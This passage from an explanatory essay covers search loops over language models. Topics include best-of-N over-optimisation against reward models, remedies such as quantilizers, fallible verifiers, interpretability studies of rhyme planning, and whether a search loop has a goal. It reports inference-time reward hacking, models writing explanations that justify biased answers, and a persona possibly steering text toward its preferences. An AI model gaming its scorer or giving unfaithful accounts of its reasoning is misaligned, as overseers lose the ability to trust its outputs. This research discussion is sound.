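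Quality rose at first and then fell. It fitted the curve

```
quality gain = d × (α − β × d),   where d = √(KL divergence)
```

with α and β depending on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with N up to 1,000, then ran a test with N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it still held. Larger reward models and more training data led to better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, training barely helped. A larger language model gained less from the search because its answers were better to begin with, and its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

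According to the curve, the search has lost all its gains when divergence reaches four times its value at peak quality. Divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so if quality peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, it returns to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million. The experiment's main limitation is that it treats the large reward model's judgements as correct, even where people would disagree with them.

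In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-N on questions with known answers, drawing 20,000 responses per question. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the GSM8K school math problems rose and then fell as N increased. By N = 8,192, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, was 5.6% less accurate than without search. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, it was 13.1% more accurate at the same N. The point at which accuracy starts to fall therefore depends on the reward model, and can be well within the range of N that developers use or beyond it.

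They also derive a limit on how far best-of-N falls short of a chosen distribution of good answers. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the limit is

```
C / N + √N × ε
```

C measures how well the model covers the good answers. If these are all the texts that meet a yes-or-no target, C is 1 divided by the reach probability, or about 19 for the lighthouse. C/N shrinks as N grows because more draws make a good answer more likely to appear. ε is the scorer's typical error on the model's ordinary answers, and √N × ε grows because more draws also bring in more unusual answers. Huang and colleagues prove that losses do grow this way on some problems. A low average error therefore offers limited protection. The flawed answers in the example add only 0.001 to the scorer's mean squared error, yet they determine almost every result when there are 10,000 candidates.

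Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking as a fall in true quality while the score and the divergence both keep rising. They call the point where the fall begins the hacking threshold. Their main theorem is that, as N grows, quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, but it does not hold for all of them. If one answer in a million were right and scored higher than the flawed ones, accuracy in the example would rise, fall below 1%, and start rising again once N passed about 7,000. For best-of-N, a single peak is guaranteed if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it.

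Beam search has the same problem, and it selects on the score many times within one text. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a maximum useful beam width that grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the quality advantage of correct paths and σ is the noise in the score. Halving the noise multiplies the exponent by four. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions. When the score was the model's own probability for the text, the best width was one, so the search gave no benefit. When the score came from a process reward model, the best width was the largest in the range.

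### Stopping earlier

The simplest remedy is to use a moderate N. In the example with flawed answers, any N from 20 to 200 gives an accuracy above 80%. But on a harder question, where the model is right 1% of the time and flawed answers are as common as before, 44 candidates give only 34%. The best N for that question is about 240, which gives 72%.

Finding a good N requires some answers whose true quality is known. HedgeTune, a procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, takes a sample of answers with both the search's score and a true quality score, and calculates the N at which average true quality peaks. Iyengar's planner uses a small set of labelled attempts to choose the number of attempts, the models and the amount of checking. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.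 A search that stops early also misses any right answer that would have appeared later.

### Selecting less strictly

A program can instead keep drawing candidates but select among them less strictly. One way is to condition instead of maximising, by weighting each solution by its score. As with the weighted votes described earlier, this is exact if the score is the true probability that a solution is correct. With an unreliable score, the weighting at least keeps rare errors rare. A designer can strengthen it by raising the score to a power. Rejection sampling gives these results in the example with the flawed answers:

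| Power of the score | Returned answer is right | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98.4% | 15 |
| 20 | 92.4% | 76 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 997 |

Weighting answers by their plain score returns too many ordinary wrong answers, because their score of 0.1 gives them too much weight. Raising the score to the power of 4 works better than best-of-N with any choice of N. A very high power is close to maximising the score and fails in the same way. Conditioning also can't correct for the errors of a verifier that only accepts or rejects. In the one-in-100 example, half of the results would still be wrong.

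Fadeeva and colleagues apply this weighting to each reasoning step, with powers from 1 to 20. They report higher average accuracy than beam search, but their method also takes a majority vote over several solutions, so part of the gain may come from the vote.

Khalaf and colleagues test soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A large λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and λ = 0 ignores the score. In an artificial test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the score misleading for only the top 5% of answers. From around 50 candidates, a well-chosen λ gave an average true quality about 10% higher than best-of-N. In a more realistic test with trained reward models, some scorers conflicted with true quality throughout, and it was best to ignore them.

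Jessica Taylor proposed another approach, the quantilizer, in 2016. It draws at random from the top fraction of the model's texts, as ranked by the score. In the example, 99% of the answers in the top 10% are right, compared with 90% in the top 1% and none in the top 0.1%. To draw from the top 10%, a program can generate 1,000 answers and pick one of the 100 highest-scoring at random. Generating more answers while keeping the same fraction makes the cutoff more accurate without making the selection stricter.

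A quantilizer that samples from the top-scoring 10% of a model's texts can make any text at most ten times as probable as it was under the model. If one text in a million is a disaster that the scorer fails to penalise, the quantilizer returns such a text at most once in 100,000 runs. The same limit applies to successes, so if one text in a million is a valid proof, the quantilizer returns a proof at most once in 100,000 runs, even with a perfect scorer. Limiting selection is therefore a poor fit for searches meant to find something very rare.

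Huang and colleagues' remedy has a similar limit. It discards texts that score below a threshold and weights each remaining text by its score minus the threshold, divided by a constant, β. The program sets the threshold so that the average weight is 1. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the method never returns the bottom 55% of texts and makes the top text about 4.5 times as probable, however many candidates it draws. In the GSM8K test with the small reward model, this turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%. With the largest reward model, the gain was 12.4%, compared with 13.1% for best-of-N, a difference within the margin of error. These results use the best β for each case, and choosing it in advance requires some knowledge of the scorer's errors.

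A remedy can also be too cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises an existing one for rejecting better answers that are only slightly unusual. It reports that its own, less conservative method kept improving on GSM8K as N grew, while ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse.

### Combining scorers

A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose half of the answers are right, and each judge accepts 95% of the right ones. Every judge rejects 70% of the wrong answers, but the other 30% are deceptive, and each judge accepts those 70% of the time. Of the answers that one judge accepts, 82% are right. This falls to 81% with a majority vote of three judges and 77% with a very large panel, because the large panel accepts nearly every deceptive answer as well as nearly every right one. If the judges' mistakes were independent, three judges with the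 same error rates would reach 90%.

According to Iyengar, when the program returns a random accepted answer, extra votes lower the accuracy ceiling exactly when they multiply the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. Real language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. They didn't meet it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

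Requiring all three judges to agree raises the figure in the example from 82% to 89%, but rejects 14% of the right answers. Each extra judgement also takes more compute.

### Using exact checks

If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, the ceiling disappears. Rejecting some right answers does much less damage. In the one-in-100 example, if the verifier accepted half of the right answers and no wrong ones, the search would need 200 attempts on average, but its result would always be right. Stroebl and colleagues count proof checkers among the verifiers that never accept a wrong answer, and note that most fields have nothing comparable.

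An exact check can test only what a program can define, which may leave out part of what the user wants. In mathematics, for example, a program can check a final answer much more easily than the reasoning behind it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand and found that some solutions passed the first but failed the second. The gap between the two methods persisted as the number of attempts grew, and these false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

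## Whether a model can aim ahead without a search loop

A search loop would add much less if the model's next-token probabilities already accounted for how the text could end. A common argument is that they can't, because the model predicts each token only from the preceding text, its errors compound, and it never revises its output.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has put this argument as a formula in talks since 2023. Suppose each new token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

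```
(1 − e)^n
```

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. LeCun concludes that more training won't solve the problem, and that a system should instead search for an output that meets an objective before committing to one.

### The three premises

The reach probability depends only on the past, which is all the model reads. Among the example model's sentences that end on "lighthouse", 76.9% continue "She followed the" with "coast". A model that had learned this figure could produce it from those three words alone. It is an open question whether a network that does a fixed amount of computation for each token can learn such figures.

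The formula for compounding errors assumes that every token is equally likely to introduce an error and that a text never recovers from one. Suppose instead that a text goes off track with probability 1% per token and, once off track, returns with probability 10% per token. In the long run, it's on track about 91% of the time. Whether recovery is possible depends on the text. A clumsy sentence needn't ruin an essay, but a proof that relies on a false line fails unless the model notices and goes back over it. The formula also doesn't determine the error rate per token, e. A model that gets 10,000-token answers right half the time would have an e of about 0.007%.

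In ordinary training, called teacher forcing, a model predicts each token of an existing text from the true tokens before it. When the model generates text, the earlier tokens include its own output and any mistakes in it. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, argue that a model trained this way never learns to handle errors that compound during generation. Reinforcement learning reduces this mismatch because the model trains on text it wrote itself, and the trained model can still run in an ordinary next-token loop.

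The third premise is right about tokens, but a model can correct itself in later text, as reasoning models do.

### The next-token form of a whole-text score

The design LeCun favours includes energy-based models. Such a model scores each complete text, so it can assess the beginning and end together, and gives the text a probability proportional to e^score. Sampling from it is hard because normalizing these probabilities requires a sum over all possible texts, and there are too many to compute it. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that for texts up to some maximum length, every energy-based model has an exactly equivalent next-token model.

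Suppose the whole-text score is a sum of scores r(s, w), one for each token w added to a prefix s. (If only finished texts have a score, all of it can go on the last token.) The equivalent next-token model gives each token the raw number

```
q(s, w) = r(s, w) + V(s + w)
V(s)    = ln( sum over all tokens w of e^q(s, w) )
```

where V is zero once the text has ended. The softmax then gives w the probability e^(q(s, w) − V(s)). V(s + w) is the combined weight, on a logarithmic scale, of all the ways the text could continue after w. Each token's number therefore includes the value of everything that can follow it.

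With the right choice of scores, this is the conditioning rule. Let r be the logarithm of the original model's probability, and give every text that misses the target a score of minus infinity. (The proof assumes finite scores, so strictly this is a limit.) Then e^V(s) is the reach probability R(s), and the token's new probability is p(w | s) × R(s + w) / R(s). The lighthouse example gives these numbers:

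| First word | r | V after the word | q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | −0.36 | −4.61 | −4.96 | 13.5% |
| coast | −1.61 | −1.61 | −3.22 | 76.9% |
| ridge | −2.30 | −3.00 | −5.30 | 9.6% |

Apart from the signs, these are the costs that A-star used for the same example.

Explicitly computing V involves the same exponential growth in work as computing the reach probability, but training can avoid the calculation. Suppose the ordinary loop writes a million sentences and we keep the 52,000 or so that end on "lighthouse". About 40,000 of them begin with "coast", so a model that learns the first-word frequencies gives "coast" a probability of 76.9% without working out where any word leads. Blondel and colleagues prove more generally that, if the functions are unrestricted, ordinary next-token training and whole-text training have the same lowest possible loss, and their best models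 define the same distribution.

The equivalence gives a next-token model foresight only about the texts it learned from. In the example, a model trained on all million sentences gives "coast" a probability of 20%, which correctly reflects everything that can follow in those sentences but doesn't help someone who wants the sentence to mention a lighthouse. Aiming at a different target requires a new distribution.

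"Unrestricted" is a strong condition because it means a table with a separate entry for every prefix, whereas a real network has to compute its answer from a limited number of parameters. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the network must then both score the next token and estimate the value of all possible futures, using an architecture that conditions only on earlier tokens. Computing exact reach probabilities is NP-hard in general, so we should not expect a network to get them right for every target.

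They also bound the damage from imperfect learning. The KL divergence between the two models is at most

```
2 × maximum length × largest error in any q
```

For a 100-token text and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 2 nats. The bound grows in proportion to length, which is compatible with LeCun's exponential, (1 − e)^n, because divergence is on a logarithmic scale and the logarithm of (1 − e)^n also changes in proportion to n.

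Another result shows that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, exists that makes the error as small as desired. However, its internal vectors have to grow with the vocabulary, and the result doesn't show that training would find this network. In experiments on artificial languages small enough to compute every total exactly, next-token and energy-based models reached the same loss at nearly the same speed. That supports the theorem, but a model of English has to account for far more possible continuations.

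### Rhymes and the words before them

Rhyming poetry is a convenient test of whether trained language models aim ahead, because the position of the rhyme is predictable. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context that the word fits (backward planning).

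The second condition excludes cases where a model represents a future word but that word doesn't affect the words before it. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" next with or without that representation. Being able to read a future word from the model's internal state is even weaker evidence of planning, because output can be predictable without a plan, as it is for a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6.

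Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku reported evidence that the model represents possible rhymes before writing a line, and that these affect the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers broke down the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each correspond to a concept, such as a particular word. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the intervention changed both the rhyme and the words before it.

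In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line on that word 70% of the time. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. This could mean that their tools missed some or that the model doesn't always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the whole experiment because the model and tools are private.

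Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler intervention on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

1. Collect 85 first lines that end on one rhyme sound, such as "-ing", and 85 that end on another, such as "-ight".
2. Record the model's internal state at the end of each line, and subtract the average for the first group from the average for the second.
3. Give the model a new line that ends in "-ing". Add 1.5 times this difference to its internal state at a single token near the end of the line, then let it write the second line normally.

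After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Google's Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most of the 23 models reached the new rhyme about as often as they normally reached the original one. The exceptions were the models that were already the worst at rhyming.

A change of rhyme alone doesn't prove that the model planned it. The intervention comes from the difference between lines ending in "-ing" and lines ending in "-ight", so it may only alter the model's record of how the first line ended. A model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would then also switch to "-ight". Maar and colleagues ran a second test, in which they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. All the models produced the intended rhyme sound more often than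 chance, even though the text no longer contained anything to rhyme with. The earlier words in the line had made that sound more likely. A last-moment choice can't explain why lines written under the intervention led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

Question answering gave a similar result. When the answer to a question was "an elephant", Maar and colleagues could push the model towards "whale" by changing its state at the question mark, and the article before the noun then shifted from "an" towards "a". This happened across all 23 models, although here the model only has to look one word ahead.

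### Which models plan, and where

The same study found a difference from Claude. Changing the state at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but changing it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, accounted for 59% to 93% of the newline effect in four examples. They took information from both the last word and the newline. When Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma3 27B from taking information from one of these two positions, the model still rhymed and planned well, but it failed when they blocked both.

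Jacopin looked for a plan at the newline in four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and didn't find one. Injecting a word's feature at the newline made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. In a broader test, Jacopin replaced the model's entire internal state at the newline with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

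These results fit those of Maar and colleagues, who could also change the rhyme in small models by intervening at the last word, but not clearly by intervening at the newline. Small models may look up the rhyme sound whenever they need it, instead of storing a chosen word before the line begins. Jacopin treats the negative result as a limit on where the Claude finding applies, not as a refutation.

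A model's size seems to affect how well it aims ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict the rhyming word. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the advantage of reading the newline instead of the first position of the new line grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The probes show that information about the rhyme is present, but not that the model uses it.

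Hanna and Ameisen tested directly whether models use a coming word to choose the words before it, in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching them off made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made failing models much more likely to write it. Smaller models sometimes represented the coming word but still wrote the wrong word before it, as in "there are 1 dog".

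In couplets, however, even the larger Qwen-3 models rarely planned far ahead. They often represented a rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that it shaped the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models, reached a more positive conclusion, probably in part because the two studies measured different things. A slight increase in words that suit an "-ight" rhyme can show up across a thousand couplets even if the model never selects "light" in advance.

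Together, the experiments are good evidence that some next-token models write towards a word several tokens before they produce it. They cover single lines and short answers in fairly small or fairly old models, so they can't show how far ahead the largest current models plan. They also don't suggest that a model can do this for every target. Rhyming couplets are common in training data, and a good predictor of couplets should produce lines that end on a rhyme.

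### Where next-token training fails

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed a simple task that next-token training fails to teach. Several paths lead out from a central point. The model reads a shuffled list of the links, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

Suppose there are five paths of four steps each. After the first step, each step is easy because the list contains only one link onward. During training, the correct first step is always in the prefix when the model predicts the second, so the model can learn to predict the last three tokens by lookup. Predicting the first token requires tracing the path back from the goal, and training doesn't supervise the intermediate steps of that trace. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models learned the lookup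 but their first step was random, which would give 20% accuracy here. The task becomes easy if the model has to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, because each token is then a lookup.

All the risk in this failure is in the first token, and a longer path adds almost none, so LeCun's formula doesn't describe it. The trained model has also failed to learn a correct plan, so a better outer loop could find the right path only by trying all five and checking where they end.

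Blondel and colleagues reply that the best possible next-token model would solve the task, so they attribute the failure to the difficulty of finding that model rather than to the training objective. They also cite work attributing the failure to misleading shortcuts and weak supervision. Their argument defends next-token models in principle, but a developer whose model has learned such a shortcut still needs another way to train it.

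*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes latent lookahead, one candidate for aiming ahead without a search loop. At a chosen point, usually right after the question, the program feeds the model's hidden state back in as if it were the next token, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Training makes the first of these hidden states predict the next token, the second predict the token after that, and so on. The hidden states can all attend to one another, so a later one can correct an earlier one. After these steps, the program uses the first hidden state to pick a visible token.

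In a small Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might allow 1 or 3. If a later cell allows only 3, the first must be 1. An ordinary model has to work this out in a single pass before it writes the first digit, whereas in this model the later cell has its own hidden state, which the first cell can read.

Noci and colleagues trained small two-layer models from scratch. The "pause" version adds the same number of blank tokens, which give the model extra computation but don't train it to predict ahead.

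| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (finding a route in a network) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Extra computation explains about half of the gain on the small Sudoku puzzles and none of it on the large ones. Depth doesn't account for the Sudoku gain, as an ordinary 32-layer model scored only 80% on the small puzzles. The maze result is weak because the difference is only six of the 200 test mazes.

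The comparison with pause tokens addresses a doubt about earlier work. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) let a model read possible continuations before predicting the next token. The model beat larger ordinary models on several tasks, but the paper couldn't rule out that on some of them the benefit came from the extra computation rather than the content of the continuations.

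Latent lookahead hasn't yet carried over to general language models. When Noci and colleagues added it to two existing models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed and about the same as with ordinary training. The behaviour seemed hard to teach to models that had already been trained.

### Search within one text

Reasoning models can get around the path problem more directly. Before answering, a model can write the path backwards from the goal, one easy lookup at a time, and then copy it out in the right order. If it starts down the wrong path, it can write that this path misses the goal and try another, so the text contains several attempts and a choice between them.

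This resembles a search loop, with some practical differences:

| | Search loop | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The model, usually in separate calls | The model, within one continuation |
| Who scores | A rule, test, verifier or judge chosen by the designer | The same model, in the text it writes |
| Rejected attempts | The program deletes them | They stay in the prefix |
| Changing the target | Replace the score | Change the prompt, or retrain if that isn't enough |

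When a model makes several attempts within one continuation, each attempt depends on the earlier ones. If the model notes that a method failed because the list was unsorted, it can sort the list first on the next attempt, whereas independent samples would each have to discover the problem. However, earlier attempts can also keep the model on a bad idea. If each attempt takes 600 tokens, the fifth begins with 2,400 tokens of rejected work in context.

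The scoring matters more when the model is a poor judge of its own work. If it accepts some wrong attempts, its accuracy is limited in the same way as that of a search loop with a fallible verifier. A search loop has the advantage that its designer can replace the judge with a proof checker or a set of tests. A reasoning model with tools can get part of this advantage by running the tests itself, but it still decides what to do about a failure.

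A written rejection of an alternative also doesn't prove that the model seriously considered it. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that justified it. Later work found the same in reasoning models. The answer may have shaped the reasoning in these cases, much as a planned rhyme shapes the line before it. A search loop at least records which candidates it generated, how it scored them and which one it kept.

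For many targets, changing the prompt is as easy as changing a score. Someone who wants "harbour" instead of "lighthouse" can ask for it. But the prompt only works if the model can understand the new target and recognise when it has met it. A search loop can select for something the model can't judge, such as a program's speed on a particular computer, as long as the loop can measure it.

### Moving the result of a search into the model

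Reinforcement learning can teach the model to produce directly what a search would otherwise have to find. In its simplest form, the model writes many texts, a program scores them, and training makes the choices in high-scoring texts more probable. Suppose a lighthouse sentence earns a reward of 1 and any other sentence earns 0. Raising the model's raw number for first word w then changes the average reward at a rate of

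```
p(w | s) × (R(s + w) − R(s))
```

For "coast" this is 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.052), or +0.0296. For "road" it's −0.0294, and for "ridge" −0.0002. Training therefore makes "coast" more likely and "road" less likely, and leaves "ridge" almost unchanged. Nobody has to calculate the reach probabilities, because sentences that begin with "coast" receive the reward more often.

The same process can reinforce the habit of checking, even if developers score only the final answer. If a line such as "let me test this on a small example" raises the chance of a right answer from 30% to 50%, texts that contain it receive more reward, and the model learns to write it more often.

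If this training only maximised the reward, the model would end up writing "coast" every time. Developers therefore commonly subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. With a penalty weight of 1, the optimal distribution multiplies each text's original probability by e^reward and rescales. A reward of 1 would make 13% of sentences end on "lighthouse", while a reward of 5 would raise that to 89% and make "coast" the first word 70% of the time. Lighthouse sentences keep their proportions relative to each other, so as the reward grows, the result approaches the original distribution conditioned on ending on "lighthouse".

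Blondel and colleagues point out that this ideal distribution is an energy-based model, which scores whole texts. The training can be seen as distilling that model into one that predicts the next token. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* calls such distillation "compiling system 2 into system 1", using psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thinking (system 2) and fast, automatic thinking (system 1).

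A developer can also run a search and train the model on its output, as Feng and colleagues did with tree search. Best-of-50 returns a lighthouse sentence 93% of the time, so a model that perfectly imitated its output would do the same in a single run. Collecting 10,000 examples takes 500,000 runs, and each later use saves 49 runs. Leaving aside the computation for training, the runs saved match the runs used to collect the examples after about 10,200 uses.

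Neither method can learn from successes that never appear, but a better search can find examples that the ordinary loop would almost never produce.

Training on search output also passes the scorer's errors on to the model. In the earlier example of a scorer that overrates one answer in 1,000, best-of-10,000 returned a flawed answer almost every time. A model trained on that output would learn to write flawed answers on its first attempt, so reducing the number of candidates afterwards wouldn't help.

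A single number per text carries limited information, even when the check is reliable. Jelassi and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model's probabilities less well calibrated. They instead train the model on its own texts by matching statistical features of those texts to features of reference answers, without a reward or verifier. In their experiments, this method was as accurate as reinforcement learning and also predicted ordinary text better. Unlike a search with an exact checker, it needs reference answers.

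## Where the goal lies when a search loop runs a predictor

A search loop and a model trained on its output can both end nearly every sentence on "lighthouse". In the trained model, the parameters account for this. In the search loop, the model is the same as before, so the system seems to have an aim that the model inside it lacks. The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

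1. The model's predictions don't depend on the target.
2. The loop selects continuations because they reach the target.
3. Whatever selects means by their effect on an outcome pursues that outcome.
4. So the loop and the model together have a goal that the model lacks.

If the argument is right, a developer can read and change the goal in the program's code. This would be an advantage over a goal that training has spread across billions of parameters.

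### Whether the model lacks the goal

In the lighthouse example, the first premise is true. The model gives "coast" a probability of 20% after "She followed the", whether or not the program is looking for a lighthouse. The search affects which prefixes the model reads next, but not the probabilities it gives to the next word after any given prefix.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, gives a general reason to separate a predictor from the goals in its text. It calls the model a simulator and the characters and processes in its output simulacra. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern people with goals but have no goals themselves. Similarly, one model can write two characters with opposite aims in a single scene, and it may have the villain fail because villains usually do. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" states that a model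 trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, at any skill level up to the limit of its own ability.

Janus argues that ordinary next-token training gives a model no incentive to make its later predictions easier by writing predictable text. The model never generates its own text during this training, so training never rewards an output for its consequences. Janus is replying to the idea that one could still describe the model as an agent whose only aim is to predict accurately, since such an agent would have a reason to write predictable text. The argument is about what training encourages, not a measurement of what a network has learned, and the essay says it applies only if the model has really learned to predict rather than picking up some other aim.

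The premise fails if the prompt states the target, because the request itself changes the model's probabilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as an agent that had to reach a goal in a grid. Its behaviour varied systematically with task difficulty but was robust to changes unrelated to the goal. Its internal state held information about the positions of the agent and the goal. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, this state also held information about longer plans, but afterwards it was more narrowly about the next move. Goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task also biased the agent.

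These results are evidence against the claim that a prompted model has no goal. But they are compatible with *Simulators*, because the essay treats the prompt as part of what specifies an agent. A different prompt could give the same parameters a different goal.

Training can also make the premise false, as when Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to use a particular word. Commercial assistants are a less clear case. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper contrasts two views of where agency lies. In one, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In the other, the model has its own agency and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Anthropic's summary of the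 proposal leaves open whether later training gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text.

*Clement Dumas's Shortform* suggests that one experiment in the post shows Claude's persona steering text towards outcomes it prefers, even outside the Assistant's turn. If so, when a search loop runs Claude, both the loop's target and the persona's preferences influence the text. Dumas also recalls an anecdote from janus about stories in which a character announces that whatever is written in a magic book will come true, then writes in it. The character's words become part of the prefix and so influence the rest of the story without any search.

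A loop can add a goal that the model doesn't have, but this doesn't show that the model has no goals.

### What counts as pursuing an outcome

The second premise needs a correction, because a loop selects by score, and over-optimisation can separate the score from the target.

The third premise may admit too much. Suppose a filter reads a thousand finished sentences and deletes every one that doesn't contain "lighthouse". It selects sentences because of the word, but few people would say it has a goal. *Simulators* makes the related point that anything can be trivially described as a utility maximiser, an agent that always chooses the action with the best expected result, so the description may explain nothing.

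One way to tighten the premise is to require that the selection make the outcome happen more often. The filter fails this test. If the thousand sentences included 52 about lighthouses, there are still 52 after the deletions. A program that calls the model until a lighthouse sentence appears passes, because it keeps producing new sentences.

The repeating program also gets around obstacles. Suppose someone bans the word "coast" and the model's other two first words keep their relative probabilities. The reach probability falls from 0.052 to 0.015, so the average number of runs needed rises from 19 to 67, but the program still produces its lighthouse sentence. We often judge whether a person has a goal by checking whether they try another route when the first is blocked.

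A stricter test would require the program to choose each step based on a forecast of where it leads. A program that applies the exact conditioning rule passes this test, but the repeating program fails because it only checks finished sentences. Both return the same sentences with the same probabilities, so anyone who adopts this test has to accept that outputs alone can't settle whether a program has a goal. The distinction isn't absurd, since the forecasting program needs only one run.

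The weaker test is enough for the arguments below. A program that passes it reliably brings about whatever outcome the program checks for, but it need not want anything or understand what a lighthouse is.

### Changing the target, then the model

Suppose we keep the same model but replace "lighthouse" with "village" in the program's code. The model gives "village" a probability of 0.30 after "road", 0.10 after "coast" and 0.20 after "ridge". Because the program now conditions on "village", it chooses a different first word.

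| First word | Target "lighthouse" | Target "village" |
|---|---|---|
| road | 13.5% | 84% |
| coast | 76.9% | 8% |
| ridge | 9.6% | 8% |

The model's parameters are the same in both cases, so the target must explain the difference. But the experiment can't detect a goal that the model pursues in both cases. If a model had learned to mention a particular brand whenever it could, it would do so whether the target was the lighthouse or the village. To find such a tendency, we would need to look for what stays the same when the target changes.

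Now suppose we keep "lighthouse" and replace the model. The program might need a million runs on average with a model trained only on recipes, but two with a model that writes about the coast. The program looks for the same word in both cases, so its goal hasn't changed, but its ability to achieve that goal has.

A search loop can supply competence as well as a goal, so the competence isn't always all in the model. In the Game of 24, for example, brute force would succeed without a language model. Some competence also depends on how well the parts fit together, as when a value function has learned from the continuations of the model it guides.

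The model can also supply part of the goal. In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 both proposed the calculations and judged them, so replacing GPT-4 would also have changed how they were scored. When a program prompts a model to choose "the best proof", the goal depends on how the model interprets "best".

When a program conditions, part of its goal is to preserve the model's tendencies, so replacing the model would also change the correct share of "coast". A program that maximises uses the model only to supply candidates, so the neat division fits maximising best.

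### Why imitating success isn't the same as planning

Those habits can be a poor guide to action. *Goal-Direction for Simulated Agents*, an essay on how to get goal-directed behaviour from predictors, gives a hypothetical example in which 1,000 people each try to turn $1,000 into $10,000. Five invest carefully, and all of them succeed. The other 995 buy lottery tickets, and 45 of them succeed. If we ask a perfect predictor what a successful person did, it should answer "bought lottery tickets" 90% of the time, because 45 of the 50 successful people did. But investing always works, and lottery tickets work only 4.5% of the time.

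The earlier result that exact conditioning always reaches the target holds when the program controls everything that determines the outcome, as in a story, where it can write that the lottery ticket wins. In the real world, it can choose the ticket but not the draw. Someone who picked an action from the conditioned distribution would succeed about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the average person and 100% for someone who invests. A conversation has the same difficulty, since the program controls only one speaker.

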